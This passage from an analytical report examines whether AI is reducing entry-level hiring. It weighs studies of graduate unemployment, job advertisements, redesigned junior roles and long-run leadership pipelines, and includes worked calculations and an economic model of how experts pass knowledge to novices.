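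In a larger study, Lambert and Schindler (2026), economists based in Britain, used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. According to Fortune (2026), they found that juniors' share of new hires had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, and that the number of entry-level hires was down 14% to 29%.

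AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, since both kinds of work happen on a screen. Researchers who study only remote work or only AI may therefore attribute the effect of one to the other. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Lambert and Schindler's findings are a problem for the cohort argument as well as for the view that AI is to blame. Workers getting older can't reduce juniors' share of new hires, even though it can reduce the number of young people in an occupation. If that share fell by as much as they report, something made beginners less attractive to employers than experienced recruits, and a slowdown that affected everyone equally would not explain the fall.

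The timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation. Offices closed in 2020, but the number of young software developers in the Stanford data did not peak until late 2022. The technology boom may have hidden the damage for two years, but in that case remote work alone would not explain when the fall began.

### Few hires and few dismissals

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made the broadest of these arguments. In his chart, unemployment among recent graduates has been above the rate for all graduates since early 2022. Slok (2026), in *Mistaking a Hiring Freeze for a Robot*, attributed the gap to a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market and described AI as a technology that companies "had barely begun to deploy when the gap emerged". He thinks the sectors where graduates are concentrated are the most sensitive to interest rates, trade disputes and slowing immigration.

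In such a market, employers keep their staff but seldom hire. People with jobs hardly notice, but new graduates depend entirely on new openings. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) traced the pattern from April 2023, when the US labour market was at its tightest. Job openings then declined steadily, while layoffs stayed historically low. The share of new graduates in work fell by 3.2 percentage points, while the share of all 25-to-64-year-olds in work barely changed. By spring 2026, the monthly US hiring rate had slipped to 3.2%, from 3.5% in March, according to The Daily Upside.

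There is other evidence that the slowdown was general:

- In LinkedIn data from July 2025, which Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level and hiring overall was 18% below.
- Unemployment since 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, according to SIEPR.
- The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years among young people without degrees as well as among young graduates, though the graduates are considerably more likely to work in exposed occupations.
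- The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) pointed to weak summer hiring of teenagers, much of it in work that AI hardly touches.

Most of these figures compare broad groups, so they could easily hide a fall limited to young people in exposed occupations. The Economic Policy Institute's finding that 85% of young graduates work in occupations with strong recent growth has the same problem, because that growth counts workers of all ages, and an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners. The St. Louis Fed's figures describe the squeeze on new entrants well, but they start five months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show that the squeeze began too early for AI to have caused it.

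Slok also defines the vulnerable sectors rather loosely. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes* that the highly exposed industries in Slok's analysis include warehousing and transport support, which are not where most graduates hope to start. Trade disputes and immigration may well have reduced employment in those industries, but this does little to explain why a bank or a software firm would take on fewer trainees.

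### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

If AI has made it much harder for graduates to find work, the effect might show up in their unemployment rate by now. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026), two economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for it in the Current Population Survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who were no longer in education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree.

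They focused on June, July and August 2026 because most new graduates start looking for work in summer. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so a fair comparison is with earlier summers. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible.

TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reported that the rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, higher than the 6.3% of summer 2022 but lower than the 7.8% of summer 2024. Fairlie and Wu found no spike compared with the previous four summers.

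A recession or a boom could hide the effect of AI by changing everyone's unemployment at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49, who have the same level of education but more experience, and with people as young as the recent graduates who don't have degrees. If unemployment rose by 1.0 percentage point among recent graduates and by 0.8 among older ones, for example, the relative rise would be 0.2 percentage points. They found no statistically significant rise relative to either group.

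Official unemployment figures generally leave out anyone who has not searched for work in the past four weeks, such as a graduate who has given up applying or is moving city before starting to look. Fairlie and Wu also counted people outside the labour force who said they wanted a job, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but they again found no significant increase in summer 2026.

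Finally, they checked whether unemployment in 2026 was linked to an occupation's AI exposure or to how much of its work people can do remotely. They reported some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where people can do more of the work remotely, which gives the New York Fed's explanation modest support. But the test is weak for new graduates, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, and those who have never worked don't have one.

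Fairlie and Wu present their results as a description of recent patterns and make no strong claim about what AI has caused.

### How large a rise the study could have missed

A rise can be real and still too small for a survey to distinguish from chance. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. Assume that the survey reaches about 1,000 of these graduates a month, or 3,000 over a summer. It interviews many of the same people in consecutive months, so their answers are worth perhaps 2,000 independent ones. For a comparison between one summer and the average of four earlier ones, with an unemployment rate of 7.3%:

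margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.073 × 0.927 ÷ 2,000 × 1.25) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

On these assumptions, an observed rise of less than about 1.3 points would not be statistically significant, and the true rise would have to be about 1.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A rise of 1.3 points would mean 13 more unemployed people for every 1,000 graduates in the labour force, on top of about 70, so the study could have missed an increase of nearly a fifth in the number of unemployed graduates. Comparisons with the other two groups are even less precise because those groups' rates are also estimates.

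An effect of the size the Stanford study suggests could therefore have gone unnoticed. In the payroll data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2% in three and a half years. Even if every lost job had left a young worker unemployed, their unemployment rate would have risen by only about two percentage points, and much of that rise would have come before 2026. Fairlie and Wu's baseline of earlier summers includes three after ChatGPT's release, so it already reflects any damage AI had done by 2024.

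Graduates can also miss out on the jobs they wanted without becoming unemployed. The survey counts a would-be programmer who takes a job in a shop as employed. Its results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment in 2026, but much weaker evidence against a gradual decline in the kind of junior job that leads to a senior one.

### The US labour market in late 2026

The latest figures fit Slok's description fairly well. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) added that revisions had removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals.

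Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Economists disagreed on whether this was good news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong", reasoning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Heather Long of Navy Federal thought it "shockingly bad", as quoted in Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

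For a new graduate, the stalled hiring probably matters more than the low unemployment rate. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that employers may be holding back on hiring because of high interest rates and inflation. Interest rates are rising again, and analysts widely expect the Fed to raise its main rate to about 4.1% on 9 December, its second increase since September. If Iscenko and Curto Millet are right about 2022, higher rates should also reduce junior hiring in finance, technology and professional services.

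### Doubters in business

Some business leaders share the economists' doubts. In September 2026 the new chief executive of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, argued that people overstate the number of entry-level jobs lost to AI, according to The Irish Times' *Number of entry-level jobs being lost to AI overstated* (2026). This claim is narrower than Slok's and is consistent with AI having cost some young people their first job.

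Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, goes much further, and Fairlie and Wu quote him as calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". He thinks AI expands the demand for labour. Rainey does credit investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, but few of those are likely to be openings for the junior analysts and programmers whom the Stanford study is about.

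The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen regards AI as a convenient excuse for layoffs at overstaffed companies. He has argued that until December 2025 AI could not do the jobs that firms were cutting. Even if he is right, his argument applies only to cuts made up to that date, and it leaves open what employers will do with the better systems they have had since.

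## The view that junior jobs are being redesigned, not removed

People who hold this view accept that AI can do much of what junior staff used to do, but they expect employers to still want them. AI usually takes over only some of the tasks in a job. The employer can rebuild the job around the rest and add work that used to come later in a career, such as dealing with clients. A trainee accountant might stop entering invoices and spend the first year asking clients about unusual ones. The number of junior jobs might then hardly change, but new recruits would start with harder work.

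Hosseini and Lichtinger's model allows for junior jobs being redesigned. Its third term is the labour that juniors spend on tasks they take over from seniors, and the redesign view is correct only if that term is large.

### PwC's evidence from job advertisements

The largest body of evidence for this view is PwC's 2026 AI Jobs Barometer, which is also the source of the jobs claim in Wilson's headline. *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (PwC, 2026), which gives the full findings, draws on more than a billion job advertisements from 27 countries, about 449 million of them American. PwC counts a job as entry-level if the employer asks for no more than two years' experience. It ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into four groups.

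The best-known result is that the junior roles most exposed to AI are seven times more likely than the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills. PwC counted a skill as new to junior advertisements in a US occupation if they mentioned it more than 10 times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. It called a new skill "traditionally senior" if employers in 2019 had mentioned it more than 50 times when advertising for experienced staff but no more than five times when advertising for juniors. Examples include people management, mentorship and strategic decision making. Such skills made up 52% of the new skills in the most exposed group and 7% in the least exposed, a ratio of just over seven.

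The sevenfold figure therefore compares lists of skills rather than numbers of advertisements. Suppose employers place 5,000 junior advertisements for an occupation and 11 mention stakeholder management. The skill would count as new, even though more than 99% of the advertisements leave it out. ITPro's *AI is creating a 'two-track' labor market* reported that the analysis covered 2.4 million US entry-level jobs, but the size of the sample doesn't change what PwC counted.

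PwC also found that US advertisements for "seniorised" junior roles, which now require senior skills, grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while advertisements for other junior roles fell by 10%. Both figures cover only the group of occupations most exposed to AI. PwC's press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), introduces AI-exposed entry-level roles and then states that "these roles" grew by 35%, which makes the growth appear to apply to all of them.

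PwC's method of labelling roles as seniorised could by itself produce some of this gap. A role counts as seniorised if its advertisements contain at least 10 mentions of a new senior skill, and growing occupations reach 10 more easily. For example, two occupations might each have had 500 junior advertisements in 2019. By 2025 one has 1,000 and the other has 200, and 2% of the advertisements in each ask for people management. The first occupation has 20 mentions and counts as seniorised, while the second has four and doesn't. Seniorised roles would appear to be growing faster even though employers in both occupations had become equally demanding.

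PwC's third finding is less encouraging. Early-career job advertisements have levelled off in the group of occupations most exposed to AI, but not in the other three groups. The data cover Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 73% of the advertisements coming from the US, and PwC warns against concluding that AI is the cause. Its web summary says the flat postings are in highly exposed "sectors", but the chart sorts advertisements by occupation. The two can differ, since an accountant at a mining company works in a highly exposed occupation but in a sector with little exposure.

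The second and third findings can both be true. If seniorised roles made up 22% of junior advertisements in the most exposed occupations in 2019, and then grew by 35% while the rest fell by 10%, the total would be unchanged and seniorised roles would make up about 30% of it in 2025. Employers would then be replacing one kind of junior job with another, much as the redesign view predicts, but most junior advertisements would still be for the shrinking kind.

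### Better jobs or a higher bar

PwC tells young workers that many of them may skip years of repetitive tasks but will need to show leadership and strategic thinking quickly. Cognizant, an IT services company that recruits many graduates, describes early-career roles as becoming "more demanding and more interesting". Fortune (2026) was gloomier, concluding from the Barometer that AI is turning entry-level jobs into jobs that entry-level workers can't get.

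The data fit both readings because job advertisements show what employers ask for, not whom they hire or what the recruits do. A bank that advertises for a junior analyst with experience of managing stakeholders might hire a new graduate and teach the skill by taking her to client meetings, or it might hire someone with two years at a rival bank. PwC would count the job as entry-level either way, since its limit is two years' experience. Employers can also lengthen their list of requirements without changing the job, with little risk of running short of applicants when hundreds of people apply for each vacancy.

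The redesign view also depends on AI taking the simpler part of a job and leaving the harder part. PwC's own classification suggests that the reverse is more common. PwC classes about 22% of advertised jobs as "professionalised", meaning that AI does the less expert tasks, as when software screens CVs and leaves a recruiter to negotiate contracts. It classes about 52% as "democratised", meaning that AI does the more expert tasks, as when software manages the inventory and leaves a clerk to move the stock. The rest have low exposure to AI.

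Advertisements for professionalised jobs have grown 39% since 2018, against 17% for democratised ones. But professionalised jobs are probably harder for beginners to get, because they no longer include the easy tasks that beginners could do. Democratised jobs should be easier to enter, though they may teach less and their advertised pay has grown more slowly. These figures cover jobs at all levels of experience, so we can't tell from them how many beginners face either change.

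PwC's company data give the optimists some support. Between 2018 and 2025, employment grew by 52% at companies in the sectors most exposed to AI and by 36% in the least exposed, which is hard to reconcile with AI removing jobs in general. But the comparison leaves out companies that closed. It also counts staff of every age, so a company could easily have grown this much while hiring fewer beginners.

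### Have employers rewritten the jobs they advertise?

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for redesign more directly. The Purdue University researchers drew a random sample of about 9.4 million advertisements from 188 million US job advertisements dated January 2021 to June 2025. One language model listed three to ten tasks from each advertisement. A second model rated each task on whether AI could at least halve the time it takes, the same test behind the Stanford study's exposure scores.

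They combined these judgements into an exposure score between 0 and 1 for each advertisement. Tasks that an ordinary AI tool could speed up this much count in full, and tasks that would need extra software count for half. Tasks linked to specialised skills count twice as much as tasks linked to general skills. In the paper's two examples, a technical consultant's job scores 0.87 and a shop assistant's scores 0.07.

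The Stanford payroll study gave each occupation a fixed score, but these scores can change when an employer rewrites an advertisement. Wang and colleagues sorted the advertisements into groups, each covering one occupation at one level of seniority in one industry, and then split the change in average exposure since 2021 into three parts:

change in average exposure = effect of a different mix of jobs + effect of different tasks within jobs + interaction of the two

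An invented example shows how the split works. Half of all advertisements are for analysts, with a score of 0.6, and half are for care assistants, with a score of 0.2, so the average is 0.40. Later, only 40% are for analysts, and employers have rewritten the analyst's job so that it scores 0.5. The average is now 0.32. The change in mix alone would have lowered it by 0.04, and the rewriting alone by 0.05. These add up to 0.09, but the average fell by only 0.08 because the rewriting now affects fewer advertisements. The 0.01 difference is the interaction.

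Neither effect measures how many people employers hire. If employers halved their advertisements for every kind of job, the mix and the tasks would stay the same and the method would detect no change. The study can therefore show that employers have rewritten jobs, but not that rewriting them has prevented cuts.

Average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. The table shows how much each part contributed from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, when the shift away from exposed work became clear. Wang and colleagues ignored plus and minus signs when calculating these shares so that opposite movements would not cancel out.

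| Advertisements | Different mix of jobs | Different tasks within jobs | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Employers were clearly redesigning jobs, but redesign on its own contributed least in junior jobs, the ones this view is about. The large interaction between redesign and changes in the mix of junior jobs advertised supports the view better. It came mainly from groups where junior advertisements became more common as their tasks became less exposed to AI, and from groups where they became less common as their tasks became more exposed. Junior jobs that employers had moved away from tasks AI does well therefore tended to become more common.

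The 18% may also be too low for entry-level jobs as a whole. Lightcast, which supplied the advertisements, labels a job junior only if the wording makes this clear, and counts jobs without clear wording as intermediate. In the sample, 7% of jobs are junior and 87% are intermediate, so many people's first jobs are probably classed as intermediate, the group in which redesign contributed 45%.

All these percentages are shares of a small change. Average exposure in junior advertisements fell by less than 4%, from 0.435 before ChatGPT's release to 0.419 afterwards. The part due to redesign doesn't seem to be a by-product of higher interest rates hitting exposed sectors. When Wang and colleagues compared only within sectors, the effect of the changed mix shrank, but the effect of changed tasks stayed about the same.

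A job can be less exposed to AI without being harder, since greeting customers and stocking shelves also score low. Senior advertisements have the highest exposure, averaging 0.58 against 0.43 for junior ones. If junior jobs had come to resemble senior jobs, their exposure would probably have risen. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign of typical senior tasks moving into junior posts at firms that adopted AI. PwC's results could still be right, because employers can ask for leadership skills in junior jobs that involve no leadership.

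### A framework and a forecast

PwC also worked with the World Economic Forum on a report about what employers should do. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work*, published in June 2026, sets out a framework with four parts:

- **Job access** is about keeping routes into work open for newcomers.
- **Job design** covers how roles change as AI alters tasks, workflows and the skills people need.
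- **Talent pipelines** are how organisations go on producing managers, specialists and leaders.
- **Education alignment** concerns whether teaching keeps up with what employers want.

Treating access and design separately is useful because an employer can design an excellent junior job and then give it to someone with experience. The report also draws on responses from more than 9,000 entry-level workers in 48 countries. According to PwC, 45% of entry-level workers spend more time working because of AI. This casts some doubt on the idea that AI relieves juniors of drudgery, though some may spend the extra time on better work or on learning the tools.

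Beatove Moreale and Leliaert (2026) admit in *AI is transforming entry-level work*, an article about the framework, that nobody has an established playbook for redesigning work. Their example is the recruitment company Randstad, where Beatove Moreale is head of human resources. Randstad has made AI training compulsory for all employees, is defining the skills each job needs, and wants its entry-level roles to centre on judgement, oversight and human contact. The article gives no figures for how many newcomers Randstad hires into these roles.

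Employers are very optimistic. Cognizant and the education company Pearson conducted the survey that Hale reported, questioning 750 HR leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Of these, 94% expected AI to create new entry-level roles, and the trade site CIO Dive said this forecast covered the next five years. In addition, 96% expected entry-level roles to turn into jobs supervising or managing AI within that time.

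The 94% could include HR leaders who expect to create one "AI workflow assistant" post and abolish ten data clerk posts. Pearson's *AI is reshaping entry-level work. Is your workforce ready?* also reports that 60% of respondents thought their learning programmes couldn't keep pace, so many expect to give beginners new work but aren't confident they can train them for it. Pearson sells training and Cognizant helps companies adopt AI, so both benefit if employers believe reskilling is the answer.

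### IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring

IBM has promised both to redesign junior jobs and to create more of them. In February 2026 its chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, told a conference in New York that the company would triple its US entry-level hiring that year, including for software developers. She accepted that AI could now do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier. Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reported that IBM's answer was to create "totally different jobs".

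*IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026) describes two of these jobs. Junior software engineers spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. New HR staff used to answer employees' questions themselves but now step in when a chatbot can't handle them. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* adds that junior developers meet clients much earlier than before, and that the company expects recruits to understand whole systems and check AI's output for quality and bias. The hiring covers software, consulting, infrastructure and marketing.

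LaMoreaux's main argument was that a company that stopped recruiting beginners would run short of mid-level managers within a few years and have to poach them from competitors at greater cost. A company that believes this has a reason to hire juniors even when AI could do their current work more cheaply.

It is harder to tell how many people IBM has hired. The company declined to give numbers when it announced the plan, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, so outsiders didn't know the starting figure. Going from 200 recruits to 600 would matter much less to graduates than going from 2,000 to 6,000. The target would also be easier to reach if 2025 was an unusually poor year for hiring.

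IBM's earlier record is mixed. In October 2025 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said he expected to hire more graduates over the next 12 months than in the past few years. A week later IBM announced that it would cut thousands of jobs by the end of the year. A spokesperson told Fortune that the cuts would affect a low single-digit percentage of staff worldwide and that, with new hiring, US headcount would stay roughly flat. IBM could still hire many more junior staff under those conditions, but the new jobs would mostly offset losses elsewhere in the company. IBM also sells AI systems for HR departments, so it has a commercial reason to say that AI and junior hiring go well together.

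The same IBM article describes a way to decide which tasks a junior should keep. Matt Beane, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and founder of SkillBench, breaks a team's work into very small pieces. He scores each piece on how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns by doing it. Employers can then automate work that teaches nothing and protect work that teaches a lot, even if AI could do it faster. This is more specific than most advice on redesign, but it requires someone who can judge what a task teaches.

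### Can people without experience get the new jobs?

Redesigned junior jobs help newcomers only if employers hire newcomers to do them. The best evidence would be how many of the people hired into these jobs had never worked in the field, which job advertisements can't show.

However, *Human Resources Director* reported on a survey by the learning-technology company D2L in which three in ten HR leaders were hiring fewer entry-level workers in favour of mid-level ones. In March, the World Economic Forum referred to reports that work people assumed AI would take from juniors was moving to middle managers and senior staff, leaving them overstretched. Where this happens, the employer has removed the junior job even though people still have to do its tasks.

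Employment data don't suggest that redesign has made up for the losses so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell 11% in the more exposed occupations, and Lambert and Schindler found that juniors' share of new hires dropped in all four countries they studied. Neither result rules out good redesigned jobs at particular companies, and Lambert and Schindler mainly blame remote work for the drop. But if employers had generally rebuilt junior jobs and filled them with beginners, neither number should have fallen this much.

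Employers can open harder jobs to beginners by changing how they select people. McKinsey screens applicants with Solve, a computer game that tests critical thinking and decision making. It requires no business knowledge, so a graduate can do well without having held a similar job. According to IBM, McKinsey planned to increase its North American hiring by 12% in 2026. Cognizant is recruiting more graduates from outside science and technology. Both companies still have to teach these recruits what experienced applicants would already know, and an employer that won't pay for this training has little reason to choose a beginner.

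## The view that fewer junior jobs today means fewer leaders later

Employers have rarely had to pay separately for this kind of training, because the work juniors did largely covered its cost. A trainee who checks invoices does work the firm needs while learning what a normal invoice looks like. People who expect a shortage of leaders argue that once AI can check the invoices, the firm has less reason to employ the trainee, and fewer people get the practice.

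A firm that cuts its junior intake saves money this year, but may not notice the loss until it needs a new head of finance and has fewer people to choose from. By then, whoever cut the intake may have left. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how juniors in complex professions normally start with limited tasks, learn from having their work reviewed, and gradually acquire the judgement that senior posts require. A firm that automates the early tasks can keep its senior staff while hiring fewer of the juniors who would have replaced them. The paper calls this mechanism plausible, but acknowledges that the labour-market findings it cites do not isolate junior software jobs.

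The argument also depends on AI affecting junior work more than senior work, since otherwise firms would need fewer leaders as well. McKinsey reports that in several common business roles, AI can automate a much larger share of juniors' tasks than of managers' tasks. If that remains true, firms will still need leaders but will lose the junior jobs that used to train them.

Several other steps in this argument are uncertain. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a November paper, concludes from earlier studies that nobody has settled how far AI reduces demand for juniors, or why it might. People may be able to learn judgement without doing routine work, and AI may be able to do much of the senior work by the time a shortage of leaders would appear.

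### Two routes to a shortage

A firm can end up short of senior people because it hires fewer juniors or because its juniors learn less. Hiring cuts are much easier to notice because they appear in payroll records and job advertisements, whereas a firm with a full graduate intake may not notice weaker learning for years. The World Economic Forum emphasised this second risk in June 2026, when it said that practice was disappearing as well as work. It said entry-level jobs had given people repeated chances to set priorities, recover from mistakes, explain what they were unsure of and earn their colleagues' trust.

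If both happen at once, the effects multiply. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which models how AI changes the mix of junior and senior staff in a firm, combines them in a "pipeline index". The index measures how much useful practice a firm's juniors get, compared with the period before AI. In words, it is:

pipeline index = (juniors now ÷ juniors before) × share of their work that juniors do without AI × (share of tasks AI cannot be trusted with now ÷ the same share before)

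The last term limits the count to practice on tasks where people cannot rely on AI's output. The firm will need experienced staff for those tasks, and people learn them by doing them. Practice on the other tasks only builds fluency that the software already provides.

In an invented example, a firm employs 30% fewer juniors, they hand a quarter of their work to AI, and the share of tasks that AI cannot be trusted with falls from 80% to 60%. The index is then 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.39. In the model, the firm would produce new seniors at about 39% of its old rate, even though it still employs 70% as many juniors as before.

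A low index does not necessarily mean a shortage, because a firm may need fewer seniors once AI covers more tasks, and the model allows firms to let surplus seniors go. The index also assumes that people learn nothing from work they hand to AI, which is probably too strict for juniors who check the output carefully and about right for those who forward it unread.

The model includes one way out, called "frontier apprenticeship", in which the firm gives juniors some of the difficult work to do without AI and accepts that they will do it less well than an experienced colleague. In the model, this is the only way to produce seniors once AI has taken over the routine core of the job. Training that used to be a free by-product of routine work would then have a visible cost to the firm.

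### How long a hiring cut takes to show

A 30% cut in recruitment is a plausible assumption. Hooijberg (2026), in *Entry-level hiring is declining. What could go wrong?*, cites a Business Insider report that PwC's US business would have almost a third fewer entry-level associates by 2028. A hypothetical firm shows how a cut of this size affects the supply of senior people, and when.

The firm recruits 100 graduates a year, and 10% of its staff leave annually. After ten years, the number left from each intake is:

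100 × 0.9^10 = 34.9

One in ten of these is fit for a senior post, so each intake eventually yields about 3.5 such people. They also leave at 10% a year, so the firm's senior bench (everyone who is fit for a senior post or already in one) settles at 3.5 ÷ 0.10, or about 35 people.

The firm then permanently cuts recruitment to 70 a year. Each smaller intake will yield 2.4 senior people instead of 3.5, but the first of these intakes will take ten years to reach senior level.

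| Years since the cut | People newly fit for a senior post that year | Senior bench | Change in the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 3.5 | 34.9 | none |
| 10 | 2.4 | 33.8 | −3% |
| 15 | 2.4 | 30.0 | −14% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 27.7 | −21% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 25.6 | −27% |

The senior bench never shrinks by more than 30%, and it takes about 16 years to shrink by half that much. The savings come much sooner. Nine years after the cut, the firm employs 456 people with less than ten years' service, down from about 651. That saves 195 salaries, and the senior bench has not yet shrunk, so an executive who judged the policy on those nine years would call it a success.

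The delay also makes the damage slow to repair. If the firm notices the smaller bench in year 15 and goes back to hiring 100 graduates, the first full intake will be ready in year 25. A shorter cut does much less harm. If the firm had reduced recruitment for only three years, the bench would have fallen by about 8% at its lowest point, in year 12, and then recovered.

These results depend heavily on how many people leave. If annual departures among the firm's junior staff fell from 10% to 6.7%, an intake of 70 would produce as many senior people as an intake of 100 used to. Separations have fallen since 2022 in the Stanford payroll data, and juniors at the AI-adopting firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied became less likely to leave. Longer stays may therefore make up for some of the lost recruits, at least until the job market recovers.

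The ten-year wait is also an assumption, and it fits heads of department better than team leaders, who might need only four or five years' experience. The World Economic Forum's forecast of a "leadership wall" within five years is therefore more believable for first-line managers than for executives. Firms that adopted AI began cutting junior hiring in early 2023, so a shortage of candidates for posts that require ten years' experience would start to appear around 2033.

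Weaker learning could reduce the supply of leaders sooner than a smaller intake would, because it also affects people who joined before the change. Someone six years into the job when AI takes over the analysis loses four of the ten years of practice. If, in addition to the hiring cut, the share of the invented firm's recruits who become fit for a senior post fell from 10% to 7%, the firm would have about 17 such people, roughly half the original number.

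### Why each firm would rather recruit trained people than train them

Even if the firm in the example could see all this coming, it might not keep hiring. Economists usually explain this by the training spillover, the benefit that other employers get when a worker trained at one firm's expense moves to them. The firm pays the full cost of training but benefits only from the workers who stay.

AI makes this old problem worse by reducing the value of what juniors produce while they learn. The figures below are invented and assume that half the juniors leave for another employer as soon as they finish training.

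| For each junior | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and supervision during training | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| What the firm would otherwise pay to get the junior's work done | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Net cost of training | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Later gain, after pay, to whichever firm employs the trained person | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Share of that gain the training firm can expect | $40,000 | $40,000 |
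| Result for the training firm | +$10,000 | −$20,000 |
| Result for all employers together | +$50,000 | +$20,000 |

Before AI, the firm made a small profit on each junior and did not need to worry about those who left. With AI it loses money on each one, though employers as a group would still gain from the training. The firm therefore does best if it stops training and recruits people trained elsewhere. Every other firm faces the same figures, and if they all stop training, there will be no trained people to recruit.

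Few trainees can afford to solve the problem by accepting $20,000 less while they learn, even though many of them will earn more later. Minimum wage laws also limit how far pay can fall. Banks are reluctant to lend against a trainee's future judgement, because they can't verify what the trainee has learned or repossess it if the trainee stops repaying the loan.

There is some evidence that good training benefits other employers. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites work by Emanuel and colleagues on software engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code and were more likely to be poached for better jobs, so some of the benefit of their colleagues' time went to competitors.

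The spillover will be stronger at some firms than at others. An employer keeps more of the benefit if its methods are unique to it or if its staff have few other jobs to move to, as in the American job market of 2026. Some large companies are still recruiting beginners. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Salesforce was hiring 1,000 graduates and interns and that Amazon planned to take on 11,000 software engineering interns during the year. In the same article, the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee warned that automating entry-level jobs could backfire by putting talent pipelines at risk.

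Many firms also seem to want trained leaders without hiring the junior staff they would need to train. According to HCAMag's *The entry-level job is disappearing*, the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that 70% of chief financial officers planned to do more succession planning and leadership development over the next three years. The article notes that this is hard to reconcile with shrinking entry-level recruitment. Succession planning can help a firm identify the best people it already has, but it doesn't give the firm more people to choose from.

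### A model of how knowledge passes from experts to novices

Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, concludes that automating entry-level work can slow an economy's growth even if every young person still finds a job, because some of them end up learning from worse teachers.

In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices all start out the same, but experts differ in skill. Their skill is tacit, and a novice can acquire it only by working alongside them. Who a novice works for determines how good an expert that novice becomes.

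An expert produces something by combining her own skill with a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines can do some of the tasks and are better at them than novices. Novices do the rest:

output of an expert's team = q × m^I × h^(N−I)

Here q is the expert's skill, N is the amount of routine work, I is the part of that work machines can do, and m and h are the productivity of machines and novices. One novice can do one unit of work, so each expert who produces anything employs N − I novices. Ide assumes N − I is greater than one.

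If there are as many novices as experts, there are then too few novices for every expert, and only the most skilled experts get any. In another invented example, there are 200 experts and 200 novices, and each working expert needs two novices. Only the top 100 experts can run a team, and all 200 novices learn from them. The weaker 100 experts pass their skills on to no one, so average skill rises in the next generation.

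If AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, so that each expert needs only 1.25 novices on average, the top 100 experts employ 125 of them. The other 75 go to the next 60 experts, who previously could not run a team. Output rises immediately because more teams are working and the machines do their tasks better than novices did. But 75 of the 200 novices now learn from people outside the top 100, and will later pass on what they learned to their own novices.

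The growth rate follows from the same logic. The experts who run teams must make up a share 1/(N − I) of all experts. Ide assumes that skill follows a Pareto distribution, the kind in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else. If x is the lowest skill in a generation, the share of experts with a skill above some level a is (a/x)^(−1/θ), where θ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best are further ahead. Setting the two shares equal gives the skill of the weakest expert who still has a team:

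a = x × (N − I)^θ

Novices copy their mentors exactly, so this is also the lowest skill in the next generation. Skill and output therefore grow by a factor of (N − I)^θ each generation, and growth slows whenever experts take on fewer novices.

If AI takes over an additional amount of work Δ, output compared with what it would otherwise have been is:

output with AI ÷ output without = (m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N−I))^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/(N−I))^(θt)

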